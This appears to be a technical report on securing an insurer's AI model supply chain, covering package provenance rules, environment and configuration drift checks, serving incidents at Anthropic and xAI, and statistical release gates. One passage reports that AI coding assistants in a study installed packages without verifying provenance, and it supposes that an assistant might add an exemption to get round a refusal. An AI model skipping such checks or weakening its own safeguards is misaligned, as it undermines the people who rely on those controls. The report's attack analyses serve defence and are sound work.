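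TanStack's maintainers call the broken tests lucky in their *Postmortem* (2026), because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. They had no alerts for their own releases and learned of the attack from outside researchers, who reported it within half an hour. Nearly all the affected packages had other packages depending on them, so npm's rules prevented the maintainers from withdrawing those releases themselves. A lock file from before the attack would have blocked the malicious versions, and a three-day waiting period probably would have too.

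SLSA also suggests independent rebuilders, which build a package from the same source code on their own machines, so a contaminated cache in the original project doesn't affect them. If the build is reproducible, they can compare the two packages and find the added code. This tests the build itself, whereas a provenance rule tests only its record. Rebuilding would not reveal malicious code in the source, and somebody has to pay for a second build of every package.

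Stricter provenance rules may help against a related attack. StepSecurity (2026) reports that in April 2026 an attacker forged a release commit for elementary-data, a Python package, and started the project's real publishing pipeline on it without changing the main branch. Whether the release carried an attestation is unconfirmed. If it did, a rule that checked only the repository and workflow would probably have admitted it, but a rule that also required a commit from the main branch might have refused it.

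### Keeping the signing identity away from the build

The insurer's own release workflow could fail in the same way. If it installs a compromised package while preparing version 7 of the claims model, the malicious code may be able to sign altered weights with the workflow's identity, and the cluster would admit them.

Nesbitt recommends building a package in one job and publishing it in another. The publishing job should only download the finished file and upload it, without restoring any shared cache or running unnecessary third-party code. The insurer can likewise use a separate signing job that has access to the signing identity and runs none of the packages used for training or conversion. LiteLLM's new pipeline similarly separates tests, security scans and publishing, so that a compromised scanner can no longer read the publishing credentials.

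PyPI also recommends requiring a person to approve each release. This would stop an intruder who can start the publishing workflow but can't approve it. It wouldn't stop code already inside an approved job, as Nesbitt points out, and the reviewer would see the correct repository and version number. Approval is more useful if the reviewer can compare the release with something independent, such as the digest from a second build.

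Even an isolated signing job will sign altered weights if an earlier job passes them to it. Before signing, the job should therefore compare the model's digest with the one the training service recorded. If the insurer quantized the model after training, the recorded digest will no longer match, so a second machine has to repeat the quantization to produce a digest for comparison.

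## pnpm's provenance rule: the cost of refusing

A provenance rule can refuse packages that attackers upload with stolen credentials, as they did with Ultralytics and LiteLLM. Before adopting one, the insurer needs to know how many legitimate releases the rule would also refuse. The best evidence comes from pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages from the npm registry and has a working rule that refuses releases on provenance grounds. The preprint *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured the rule's effect on 1,997 packages.

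No comparable study of a model registry seems to exist. The closest, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of quantized models in GGUF format to see whether an outsider could rebuild the files exactly from the published information. No repository recorded the build environment, so a gate that required this record would refuse all 198. Some of those refusals would be unnecessary. In four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and reproduced 7 of 8 files bit for bit. The study did not measure how often a working gate refuses a model.

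### Most packages have no attestation

The simplest rule would require an attestation for every package. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest releases on npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had an attestation, depending on the registry, so the rule would refuse more than 93% of the packages on each.

Signed provenance is more common among popular packages. Santos-Grueiro found it for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, counting only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. Even so, the simple rule would refuse about half of the popular packages.

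Records are scarce for models too. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so a gate could not easily have checked even those signatures. Of the 1.9 million models that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted on the site, 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset.

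Requiring attestations might also achieve less than one would expect from the numbers. Solarin and colleagues could rebuild attested packages more often than others, but mainly because the projects that publish attestations have tidier builds. When they rebuilt the same packages with and without the recorded provenance, using it raised the success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### Comparing a release with earlier ones

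pnpm doesn't require evidence from every package. It refuses a release only if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.21*, announced this setting, called "no-downgrade", and it remains off by default.

In pnpm 10, a release has rank 2 if a trusted publisher (a workflow registered with npm) uploaded it, rank 1 if it has only provenance and rank 0 if it has neither. If e(v) is the rank of version v, pnpm refuses a stable version when

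e(v) < max e(u),

where u runs over every stable version published before v. Publication dates determine the order, so a release numbered 6.3.1 can fail because of an earlier release numbered 7.5.2. If a package has never published evidence, the maximum is 0 and pnpm refuses nothing.

In July 2024, version 6.19.3 of the package undici-types was published without its usual provenance, although the publishing account was the same. pnpm refuses that version and the next seven, which were released before version 7.1.0 restored the provenance.

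The rule also fails open in some setups. Some private registries and mirrors leave out publication dates, and according to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, pnpm then skips the check with a warning. An insurer that downloads packages through an internal mirror could therefore turn on the rule and get no protection. Setting minimumReleaseAgeIgnoreMissingTime to false makes pnpm refuse instead.

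### What the rule blocked

On 27 September 2026, Santos-Grueiro used pnpm 10.29.3 to resolve the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 others drawn at random from those updated most recently. The rule blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). With the rule switched off, 91 of these 92 packages installed successfully. In a second random sample a week later, the rule blocked 9.2%.

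Most of the blocked packages had nothing wrong with their own evidence. In 15 of the 16 cases involving popular packages, pnpm rejected a dependency, and one rejected dependency stops the whole installation. The 92 failures came from 34 releases.

One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 popular failures. In June 2023, the maintainers of semver, a package for comparing version numbers, published version 7.5.2, with provenance, to fix a denial-of-service vulnerability. A month later, one of them backported the fix to the older 6.x line for users who hadn't moved to the newer one, and uploaded it by hand as version 6.3.1, without provenance. Because 7.5.2 had provenance, pnpm reports a "possible package takeover" and refuses to install a genuine security fix.

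The 1.6% figure probably understates the inconvenience. All 16 packages are build, lint or test tools, including Babel and ESLint plugins, and a project that uses any of them can't complete a fresh install. Resampling the blocked releases gives a range of 0.0% to 4.5% for popular packages, which is wide because the estimate depends heavily on semver.

Newer versions of pnpm can sometimes avoid the failure by choosing an older release that passes. With its default settings, version 12.9.1 did this for 13 of the packages and still failed on 73. Installing the older release keeps the installation working, but if the refused release is a security backport, the older one may still contain the vulnerability it fixes.

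### Attacks with nothing to compare

The rule can detect an attack only if the package had published evidence before. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 compromised established packages. Of these, 289 (17.5%) had earlier evidence. The interval is wide (6.5% to 43.9%) because two campaigns accounted for about half of the 289.

The preprint also reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases. The rule flags 17 of those releases, in five attacks. It misses the four LiteLLM and Telnyx releases because neither project had previously published attestations. LiteLLM adopted attestations after the attack, and the rule then flags 56 legitimate LiteLLM releases that lack them.

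The registries have removed the malicious releases, so these results assume that those releases had no evidence. They also assume that attackers wouldn't add any. With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past pnpm's check by adding evidence. For 13 of these, they needed only to match earlier provenance. pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not which repository it names, so an attacker could have built the package in their own repository. The other two were versions of axios, a widely used package for web requests. The attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a new trusted publisher. As more projects publish provenance, attackers will have more reason to add evidence to malicious releases.

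### The same record for a backport and a takeover

The axios attack shows why no adjustment to the ranks would solve the problem. The maintainers published version 0.30.3, a release on an older line, without provenance. On 31 March 2026, the attacker used the same account to publish 0.30.4 on that line, also without provenance. Both releases have the same rank and publisher, so the rule has to treat them alike. The only difference in the public record was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed but could have left as it was.

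A pnpm user had proposed comparing releases only within the same major version, which would let semver 6.3.1 through. A maintainer replied that a stolen token can publish on any line. Santos-Grueiro tested this proposal and two others:

| Rule | Popular installs that fail | Recently updated installs that fail | Malicious releases refused, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with all earlier releases | 16 | 76 | 17 |
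| Compare only within the same line | 2 | 31 | 14 |
| Compare with all, but skip releases over 30 days old | 0 | 19 | 16 |
| Accept only evidence from the package's known repositories | 16 | 70–75 | 17 |

The second and fourth rows are minimums, because pnpm reports only one blocked release per failed install and there may be more. The third row comes from a separate run two days later. Comparing versions only within a release line removes most of the failures among popular packages, but admits axios 0.30.4 and two malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier. The age limit does best in the table only because the popular packages' backports are old and the attacks ended quickly. It would refuse a new security backport for its first 30 days, when users need it most.

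Requiring a known repository would stop attackers who add provenance from another one. pnpm would still refuse manual backports, so maintainers would have to publish them through the normal workflow, which is feasible. In April 2026, the uuid project fixed a vulnerability in three older release lines, publishing two of the fixes through its trusted publisher and one by hand. pnpm refused only the manual release, and accepted the fix once the project republished it through the workflow five days later. The insurer can avoid the problem for its own models by sending every emergency fix, including fixes to old versions, through its release workflow.

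If a gate compares the signer's full identity, including the branch or tag, a project that signs each release from a new tag appears to have a new signer every time. Santos-Grueiro found that such a comparison would raise an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two keyless-signed releases. Ignoring the branch and tag reduces this to 13.9%. For most projects, a sensible compromise is to require the same repository and workflow file, accept any tag, and check the branch when a release comes from one.

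### How exemptions accumulate

pnpm added exemptions in the release after the one that introduced the rule. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.22*, shows how to exempt a package or particular versions of it. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that enable the rule, of which 37.1% exempt at least one release. Most of these exemptions are narrow, and 994 repositories name semver 6.3.1 exactly. This admits one release that somebody can review and leaves the rule in force for the rest.

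But 290 repositories exempt whole packages. If a team had exempted all of axios after pnpm refused version 0.30.3, pnpm would also have accepted the attacker's 0.30.4. By default, pnpm doesn't delete exemptions that a project no longer needs.

Another package manager, aube, has the same rule and exempts 12 packages for all its users. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists them under the heading "Wall of shame" and says they had triggered legitimate failures. The list includes eslint-config-prettier and ua-parser-js, which attackers have hijacked before. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, pnpm's rule flags all four malicious eslint-config-prettier releases, so the default exemption removes a check that could have helped in a known attack. aube advises users to look first for a release that still has evidence, then to exempt a single reviewed version, and to exempt a whole package only if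 its release process is inherently inconsistent.

### Waiting a day

A simple delay does better than the provenance rule on the same attacks. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day wait keeps out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait keeps out 40. The larger set of malware advisories suggests a somewhat lower rate for the one-day wait, since 76% of its 4,229 malicious versions had an advisory within a day. That figure may understate how well the wait works, because advisories often appear after the registry has removed the package.

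The provenance rule flags all five releases that lasted longer than the one-day wait, so the two controls together would have stopped all 41. That is a good reason to use both, though the result depends on attackers not adding provenance evidence to their releases.

Since version 11, pnpm has by default waited until a release is a day old before installing it, but it still installs a newer one if no older release fits the requested range. If a project sets the wait explicitly, even to the same 1,440 minutes, pnpm refuses the install instead. Of 588 repositories that combined a wait with an age limit after which the provenance rule no longer applies, 157 set the limit no longer than the wait. In those repositories, a release is already too old for the provenance check by the time pnpm would install it, unless the project has exempted it from the wait.

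### Assistants that install without checking

AI coding assistants now install many packages on developers' behalf. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026), a September preprint, tested whether they look at provenance first. It used copies of six research-software projects. Some copies had valid signatures, attestations and other evidence added, some had signatures or attestations from the wrong issuer, and some had no added evidence. Three models received 1,920 installation tasks, and three more capable ones completed a further 194. Shan scored the assistants from logs of their actions and ignored what they claimed to have done.

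No assistant ran a verification command in any of the 2,114 trials. In 9 of the main study's 1,920 trials, all with Claude Sonnet 5, the assistant opened a file containing evidence before deciding whether to install. Asking for approval before each command made no measurable difference, but a script granted every request, so the study doesn't show what a human reviewer would have done.

The setting was also artificial because the test machines had no network access, so most installation commands failed and assistants could not consult a public transparency log. Each assistant also received a single fixed prompt. An assistant explicitly told to verify a package, and given the tools to do so, might behave differently. The study is by one author and covers only six projects, so the result may not apply to ordinary packages from npm or PyPI.

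There is still good reason to put the check in the package manager or the program that runs the assistant. pnpm applies its rule whether a person or an assistant starts the installation. An assistant that can edit the project's settings could respond to a refusal by adding an exemption, though Shan did not test this. The insurer should therefore require a person to approve changes to those settings.

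## Modelstamp and Argo CD: comparing the recorded state with the running one

Package rules control what the insurer installs, but its servers keep changing after a model passes the gate. Suppose the insurer also uses a small model to score each claim for fraud. An engineer built it with scikit-learn, a Python library for classical methods such as decision trees, and saved it with joblib, which stores Python objects in a format related to pickle. The file contains the numbers the model learned, but the code that turns them into a score is in scikit-learn. If a colleague later rebuilds the server with a newer version of scikit-learn, the unchanged file will still pass its digest check, but the scores may change or the model may not load.

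scikit-learn doesn't support loading a model under a different version and warns when this happens, as Dhekne points out. But the warning appears during loading, too late to stop malicious code in the file. Her library Modelstamp makes the comparison before loading.

### What Modelstamp records and compares

When the engineer saves the fraud model through Modelstamp, the library writes a JSON manifest beside it. The manifest contains the model's size and digest, the Python version and implementation (usually CPython), and the platform. It also lists the installed versions of up to nine packages: scikit-learn, NumPy, SciPy, pandas, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, joblib and statsmodels.

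Modelstamp compares only the packages that its rules associate with the model. For a scikit-learn model, these are scikit-learn, NumPy, SciPy and joblib. Call this set R. If v(p) is the version of package p at saving and v′(p) its version at loading, Modelstamp reports environment drift when

v(p) ≠ v′(p) for any p in R, or any p in R is missing,

or when the Python version, implementation or platform differs. The set R is an approximation. If the insurer uses pandas to prepare the fraud model's inputs, a new pandas version could change the scores, but Modelstamp wouldn't report it.

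The load() function works in this order:

1. It reads the manifest and checks its format.
2. If the insurer uses a secret key, it authenticates the manifest.
3. It finds out from the manifest whether to use pickle or joblib.
4. It confirms that the model file exists and checks its size and digest.
5. It compares the recorded environment with the current one.
6. It loads the model.

According to Dhekne, verification and loading use the same open file, so an intruder can't bypass the digest check by replacing the file between the two steps.

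### Fourteen changes of environment

Dhekne tested Modelstamp 0.1.4 in 14 controlled scenarios, each time saving a model in one Python 3.11 environment and checking it in another. A relevant package changed in ten scenarios. In the other four, either nothing changed or only unrelated packages did. Modelstamp gave the expected result every time.

In one scenario, six unrelated packages changed, including requests and PyYAML, and Modelstamp reported nothing. When scikit-learn also changed from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, Modelstamp reported only that change. In another scenario, which used a LightGBM model with a scikit-learn interface, Modelstamp detected that the underlying scikit-learn version had changed from 1.3.2 to 1.9.0.

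These results show that the software behaves as specified. They don't estimate how much drift it would detect in practice, because Dhekne chose the changes and derived the expected results from her own design. Some of the tests were also easy to pass, because Modelstamp couldn't have reported any of the six unrelated packages, since none is among the nine it records. Only the pandas scenario tested whether it ignores a package that it records but considers irrelevant. Every environment ran Python 3.11, so the scenarios didn't test a move to another Python release.

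### Forgery and replay

Modelstamp can authenticate a manifest with an HMAC, a code computed from the manifest and a secret key that the producer and verifier share. Someone who edits the manifest without the key can't produce a matching code. Dhekne's eight trust scenarios cover manifests with and without this protection:

| Change | Verifier requires the key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model altered, manifest unchanged | No | Refused |
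| Digest in the manifest edited | No | Refused |
| Model and manifest both replaced | No | Accepted |
| Description of the model edited | No | Accepted |
| Authenticated pair replaced by an unauthenticated one | Yes | Refused |
| Replacement authenticated with an untrusted key | Yes | Refused |
| Replacement authenticated by someone who holds the shared key | Yes | Accepted |
| Older valid pair put back | Yes | Accepted |

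All eight results matched the predictions, including the four acceptances. Modelstamp isn't designed to stop forgery by someone who holds the key or replay of an older pair.

The forgery matters because every server that verifies the fraud model needs the same key that authenticates it, so an intruder on any of those servers could authenticate a replacement. With an OpenSSF signature, the servers need only a public key, which can't sign anything. The insurer could put the model and its manifest in one directory and sign the directory, which would also protect the environment record. It can guard against a replay by fixing the approved digest in its reviewed settings, as it does for the claims model.

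### Drift produces only a warning by default

Modelstamp's load() always stops on a wrong digest or a failed authentication, but by default it responds to environment drift by printing a warning and loading the model anyway. It refuses to load the model in that case only if the user sets on_mismatch="raise", while "ignore" turns off the warning. Version 0.1.5, released in September 2026, has the same default.

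Since drift may be harmless, a warning is a reasonable default for an analyst who will read it. But when a server restarts overnight, the warning probably goes into a log while the model scores claims, so a fail-closed pipeline needs "raise" instead.

With "raise", a security update to NumPy would stop the fraud model from loading until someone approved the new environment. A routine operating-system update might do the same if the recorded platform includes the kernel version. Dhekne suggests that future versions could let detected drift trigger an external compatibility test. The insurer can already test the model itself under the new software in an isolated environment and save it again if the scores are acceptable. Saving again is necessary because only save() writes a manifest, but it may change the file's bytes, so the insurer would also have to sign the model again.

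Before deployment, the insurer can also run "modelstamp check", which compares everything without loading the model. The command returns 0 if everything matches, 1 if something doesn't and 2 if it can't read the manifest. A script that blocks the release only on 1 would fail open when the manifest is missing. The check also has to run inside the image that will serve the model, because otherwise it compares the manifest with the software on the build machine.

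### Pinning the container image

Modelstamp 0.1.4 doesn't track PyTorch, TensorFlow or Transformers, the libraries behind most language models. It also doesn't record GPU drivers or the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on its GPUs. It is therefore a poor fit for the insurer's claims model, which also uses Safetensors rather than pickle or joblib. If someone saved a PyTorch model through Modelstamp, the comparison would presumably cover little more than Python and the platform, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the model's environment hadn't changed.

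Pinning the server's container image by digest covers much more, because the digest fixes every file in the image, including PyTorch and any packaged CUDA libraries. But a container uses the kernel and GPU driver of the machine it runs on, and the same image may start on a different type of GPU. The insurer needs to record the kernel, driver and GPU type separately and compare them when the server starts.

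An image digest changes whenever a rebuild alters a file, even if the only difference is a new version of `requests`. The digest doesn't identify what changed, but Modelstamp can name the package. The image digest also doesn't record which model the insurer tested with that image, so both digests should appear in the same reviewed deployment file. Modelstamp is still useful where analysts load the fraud model outside a container.

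### What Argo CD compares

Environment checks don't cover the settings that control how a server uses its model. Argo CD, an open-source deployment tool for Kubernetes, compares those settings with an approved copy in a Git repository. Argo CD's *Core Concepts* calls the version in Git the target state and the version in the cluster the live state. If the two differ, Argo CD marks the application OutOfSync. Syncing applies the target state to the cluster.

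By default, Argo CD refreshes its view of an application whenever one of the application's resources changes, according to Argo CD's *Reconcile Optimization*. It can therefore detect an edit in the cluster even when nothing has changed in Git.

Argo CD's *Diff Strategies* describes the default as a three-way comparison of the live state, the target state and the configuration last applied. This comparison can miss a setting that someone adds to the cluster if the setting was never in Git. The insurer should therefore set important values explicitly in Git, even when they match the defaults.

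Operators can also tell Argo CD to ignore particular fields. One example in the documentation ignores the number of running copies for every deployment, which is sensible if another program adjusts that number. If an operator ignored the field that selects the model version, Argo CD would not report an edit to it.

False alarms create pressure to add such exclusions. Argo CD's *Diffing Customization* explains that an application can be OutOfSync immediately after a successful sync and lists mutating webhooks among the causes. This could happen if Kyverno replaced an image tag with a digest in a resource that Argo CD compares with Git. Writing the digest into Git avoids the difference.

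### One routing change, three responses

Suppose an insurer receives 20,000 claims a day, and its approved settings send them all to version 7 of the claims model. At 18:00 on Friday, an engineer investigating a fault edits the routing rule in the cluster to send a tenth of claims to version 6, and forgets to undo the change.

**Reporting.** By default, Argo CD marks the application OutOfSync and leaves the edit in place. If nobody looks until 08:00 on Monday, 62 hours later, version 6 will have handled

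20,000 × (62 ÷ 24) × 0.1 ≈ 5,170 claims.

The insurer at least needs an alert that reaches someone at the weekend.

Turning on automated sync doesn't by itself undo the edit. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, changes in the live cluster don't trigger a sync by default, and Argo CD won't normally sync the same commit twice. The edit would last until the next commit to Git, which could remove it unexpectedly.

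With a separate option, self-heal, turned on, Argo CD restores the approved settings after five seconds by default. At 20,000 claims a day, one arrives about every four seconds, so version 6 would probably handle no more than one claim before the routing returned to normal.

Self-heal also reverses edits that the insurer needs. If version 7 started approving fraudulent claims and the engineer moved all traffic to version 6, Argo CD would move it back to version 7 within seconds. The engineer also couldn't use Argo CD's rollback function, which doesn't work while automated sync is on. The engineer has to make the emergency change in Git, and Argo CD should pick it up within about three minutes at the default interval.

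Deleting something from Git doesn't remove it from the cluster by default either. If the insurer withdraws version 6 by deleting its settings from the repository, automated sync leaves version 6 running unless the operator has also turned on pruning.

If the engineer makes the same routing change in Git, self-heal won't stop it, because Argo CD treats whatever is in Git as approved and deploys it. To block such changes, the insurer can require a trusted signature on commits. According to Argo CD's *Overview* of source integrity, an application whose source doesn't meet the criteria will not sync and shows an error. If the engineer's commit lacked a trusted signature, the cluster would therefore keep sending all claims to version 7.

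This protection is optional, and operators can configure it too loosely. Argo CD's *Git GnuPG signature verification* describes three modes. "None" accepts unsigned commits. "Head" checks only the commit or tag that Argo CD is about to deploy, so an unsigned routing change passes if a colleague adds an unrelated signed commit on top. "Strict" also checks the earlier commits, back to a signed commit in which someone has explicitly vouched for the history before it. Argo CD doesn't verify repositories that match no policy. Even in strict mode, the engineer could sign the routing change with their own trusted key, so the insurer still needs a colleague to review it.

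The signature rule doesn't apply to the original edit, because the engineer changed the cluster directly and bypassed Git. To refuse that edit, the insurer needs Kubernetes permissions or an admission policy that lets only Argo CD's account change the routing rule. The table shows how the combinations would handle the change, assuming that the commit is unsigned:

| Configuration | Edit made in the cluster | Same edit committed to Git |
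|---|---|---|
| Argo CD defaults | Reported, stays in force | Reported, waits for a manual sync |
| Automated sync | Reported, stays until a later sync | Deployed |
| Automated sync and self-heal | Reversed | Deployed |
| The same, with signed commits required | Reversed | Refused |
| The same, with cluster edits restricted to Argo CD | Refused | Refused |

Requiring signatures may also let an unsigned commit disable self-heal. Argo CD doesn't attempt an automated sync while an application is in an error state, and an unsigned commit probably causes one. Self-heal would then stop working until someone fixed the repository. An intruder who can write to both Git and the cluster could push an unsigned commit and then edit the routing rule, and Argo CD wouldn't undo the edit. Restricting edits in the cluster closes this gap, and the insurer should also treat the signature error as urgent.

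Deployment freezes can interfere in a similar way. Argo CD's *Sync Windows* explains how to block syncs during set periods, such as a holiday. Argo CD allows every sync if no window is defined. A window that denies syncs also blocks automated ones. These should include self-healing, so an edit made in the cluster during a freeze could remain until the freeze ends.

Argo CD can only compare settings that the insurer keeps in Git. If the claims server reads its system prompt from a database, someone could rewrite the prompt and Argo CD would still show the application as synced. The insurer could store the prompt in Git, or put the prompt's digest in the deployment settings and have the server reject a prompt that doesn't match it.

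## Claude in August 2025 and Grok in May 2025: changes outside the weights

Comparing a server's settings with an approved copy reveals unapproved edits, but it misses approved changes that make the answers worse. Both kinds of change have affected widely used chatbots without any reported change to the weights. In August 2025, Anthropic itself deployed faulty serving software and settings for its Claude models. In May 2025, someone changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok without the required review.

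### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September.

On 5 August, Anthropic began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8% of them, to servers configured for an upcoming version that accepted much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

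**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. The postmortem doesn't give the share of requests affected.

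A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from the most probable candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), it deployed new code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong ones, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but did not give the share of requests affected. It rolled back the code for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus on 12 September,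 and later switched to an exact method.

Anthropic's normal process included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial with a small group of users. The evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often still reaches the right answer after an isolated mistake. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and users' complaints looked random because each fault affected different platforms at different rates.

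Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### The edited Grok prompt

A system prompt is the instructions an operator gives a model before each conversation. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then commented on "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about unrelated subjects.

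The change bypassed xAI's existing code review for prompts. xAI didn't explain how, or name the person responsible. It announced three controls:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- A monitoring team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

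The review process had failed before. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that an unapproved prompt change in February had briefly made Grok censor answers about Musk and Donald Trump.

Publishing the prompts also proved unreliable. In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed an instruction in its system prompt. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this instruction doesn't appear in the published prompt history, which xAI updated by hand. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traces the incident to an update to "an upstream code path". Anyone who reviewed the published prompt therefore probably didn't see everything Grok received.

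### Which control could have stopped each change

The table compares three controls using what the companies have disclosed. "Signed settings" means a server refuses to run with any prompt or configuration that lacks a valid signature from the release process.

| Change | Signature on the weights | Signed settings | Test of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | No | Probably not: the error was in the company's own routing | Unlikely at 0.8% of requests, more likely at 16% |
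| Corrupted Claude output | No | No: the company would have signed the wrong configuration | Probably, with a check for unexpected characters |
| Compiler bug | No | No: the company deployed the code on purpose | Only at the affected batch sizes and configurations |
| Edited Grok prompt | No | Yes, if no employee could sign alone | Yes, if the edit couldn't take effect before the test |

A signature on the weights would have been valid throughout all four incidents. Signed settings help against a person who bypasses the approval process, but not against a mistake approved through that process.

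An output test can find such mistakes. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B that scored 17.7% on a set of benchmarks, against 57.2% for the original. When they spot-checked the same files in another serving program, the drop in score was much smaller. They suspect a bug in vLLM, the program they used for the main test. A signature on the files would have been valid in both programs.

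### Signing prompts and serving settings

The insurer's reviewed deployment file already contains the digests of the claims model and its server image. The insurer can add the system prompt's digest and settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), and have the release workflow sign the file after a colleague approves it. When a server starts, it verifies the signature and exits if anything it is about to use differs from the file.

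The server should hash the prompt after all other software has added its text. If it checks only the prompt file, a program that handles the prompt later can insert an instruction. Many prompts also include the current date, which would change the digest every day. The insurer can sign a template that marks where the date goes, and have the server accept only a date there. Checking the prompt on every request would also catch an edit made while the server is running. At the rate Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, hashing a 10 KB prompt takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

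*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release gate that also examines the running server. The server must report the digest of the approved adapter and repeat up to eight test tasks, and at least 75% of its answers must agree with those from the earlier evaluation. A check that nobody ran counts as failed. Checking both the digest and the answers is a good design, because a server can report the right digest and still give wrong answers, but eight tasks reveal only severe faults. If a fault changed 16% of answers at random, the gate would reject the server only about 12% of the time, because at least three of the eight answers would have to differ.

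### Why "no significant fall" is a weak test

Suppose the insurer wants to change the claims model's prompt. It tests the old and new versions on 200 prompts each, chosen independently, and they score 90% and 88%. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. At the usual 5% level, a fall is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or about 5.1 points here. A gate that blocks only significant falls would therefore admit the new version.

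Under this rule, smaller tests are easier to pass. With 20 prompts per version, even a fall from 90% to 70% would not be statistically significant. In effect, the gate fails open, because it allows a release when the evidence is inconclusive.

A non-inferiority rule requires evidence that any fall is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. If f is the observed fall, s its standard error and m the margin, the gate admits the new version only when

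f + 1.645 × s < m.

The left side is a one-sided 95% bound, which the true fall exceeds in only about 5% of tests. In this example it is

2 + 1.645 × 3.1 ≈ 7.1 points.

The new version could be about 7 points worse, so a gate with a 3-point margin blocks it. The insurer can then collect more evidence or keep the old version.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared the two approaches in simulations. In one setting, a new model was worse than the tolerance allowed in one of 32 categories, with 512 test examples in each. A gate that blocked only detected harm released this model in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority gate released it in 2.6%. The model exceeded the tolerance by only a tenth, so the contrast is less alarming than it looks. But the insurer chose its tolerance for a reason, and the first gate almost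 never enforces it near the limit.

With a single category, the lenient gate released the harmful model in 92.7% of trials. With more categories, it released the model more often because it required stronger evidence of harm in each to avoid false alarms. A non-inferiority gate that requires every category to pass doesn't need this correction. The insurer can therefore test motor, home and travel claims separately without weakening the gate, though a good model has more chances to fail.

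Comparing the observed fall directly with the margin is simpler but unreliable. In the same simulations, this rule released the harmful model about 41% of the time. It can also refuse harmless changes. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested a fixed-threshold gate on deliberately damaged prompts, using 60 support tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety constraints cut the share of answers that followed policy by 97 and 93 points, and the gate refused both. It also refused a prompt that lowered the share by only 2 points on one dataset, a difference of about one ticket, which could easily be chance.

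### How many prompts the gate needs

A non-inferiority gate with too few prompts refuses most good releases. If both versions are truly 90% accurate, a test with 200 prompts each passes only about 26% of the time. To pass 80% of the time with a 3-point margin, each version needs

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,240 prompts,

where 0.842 is the value that corresponds to 80%. A 1-point margin would require nine times as many, or about 11,100.

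Zhang and colleagues had this problem with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. Their gate rejected every proposed update and kept the old model, even when further training had raised the average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%.

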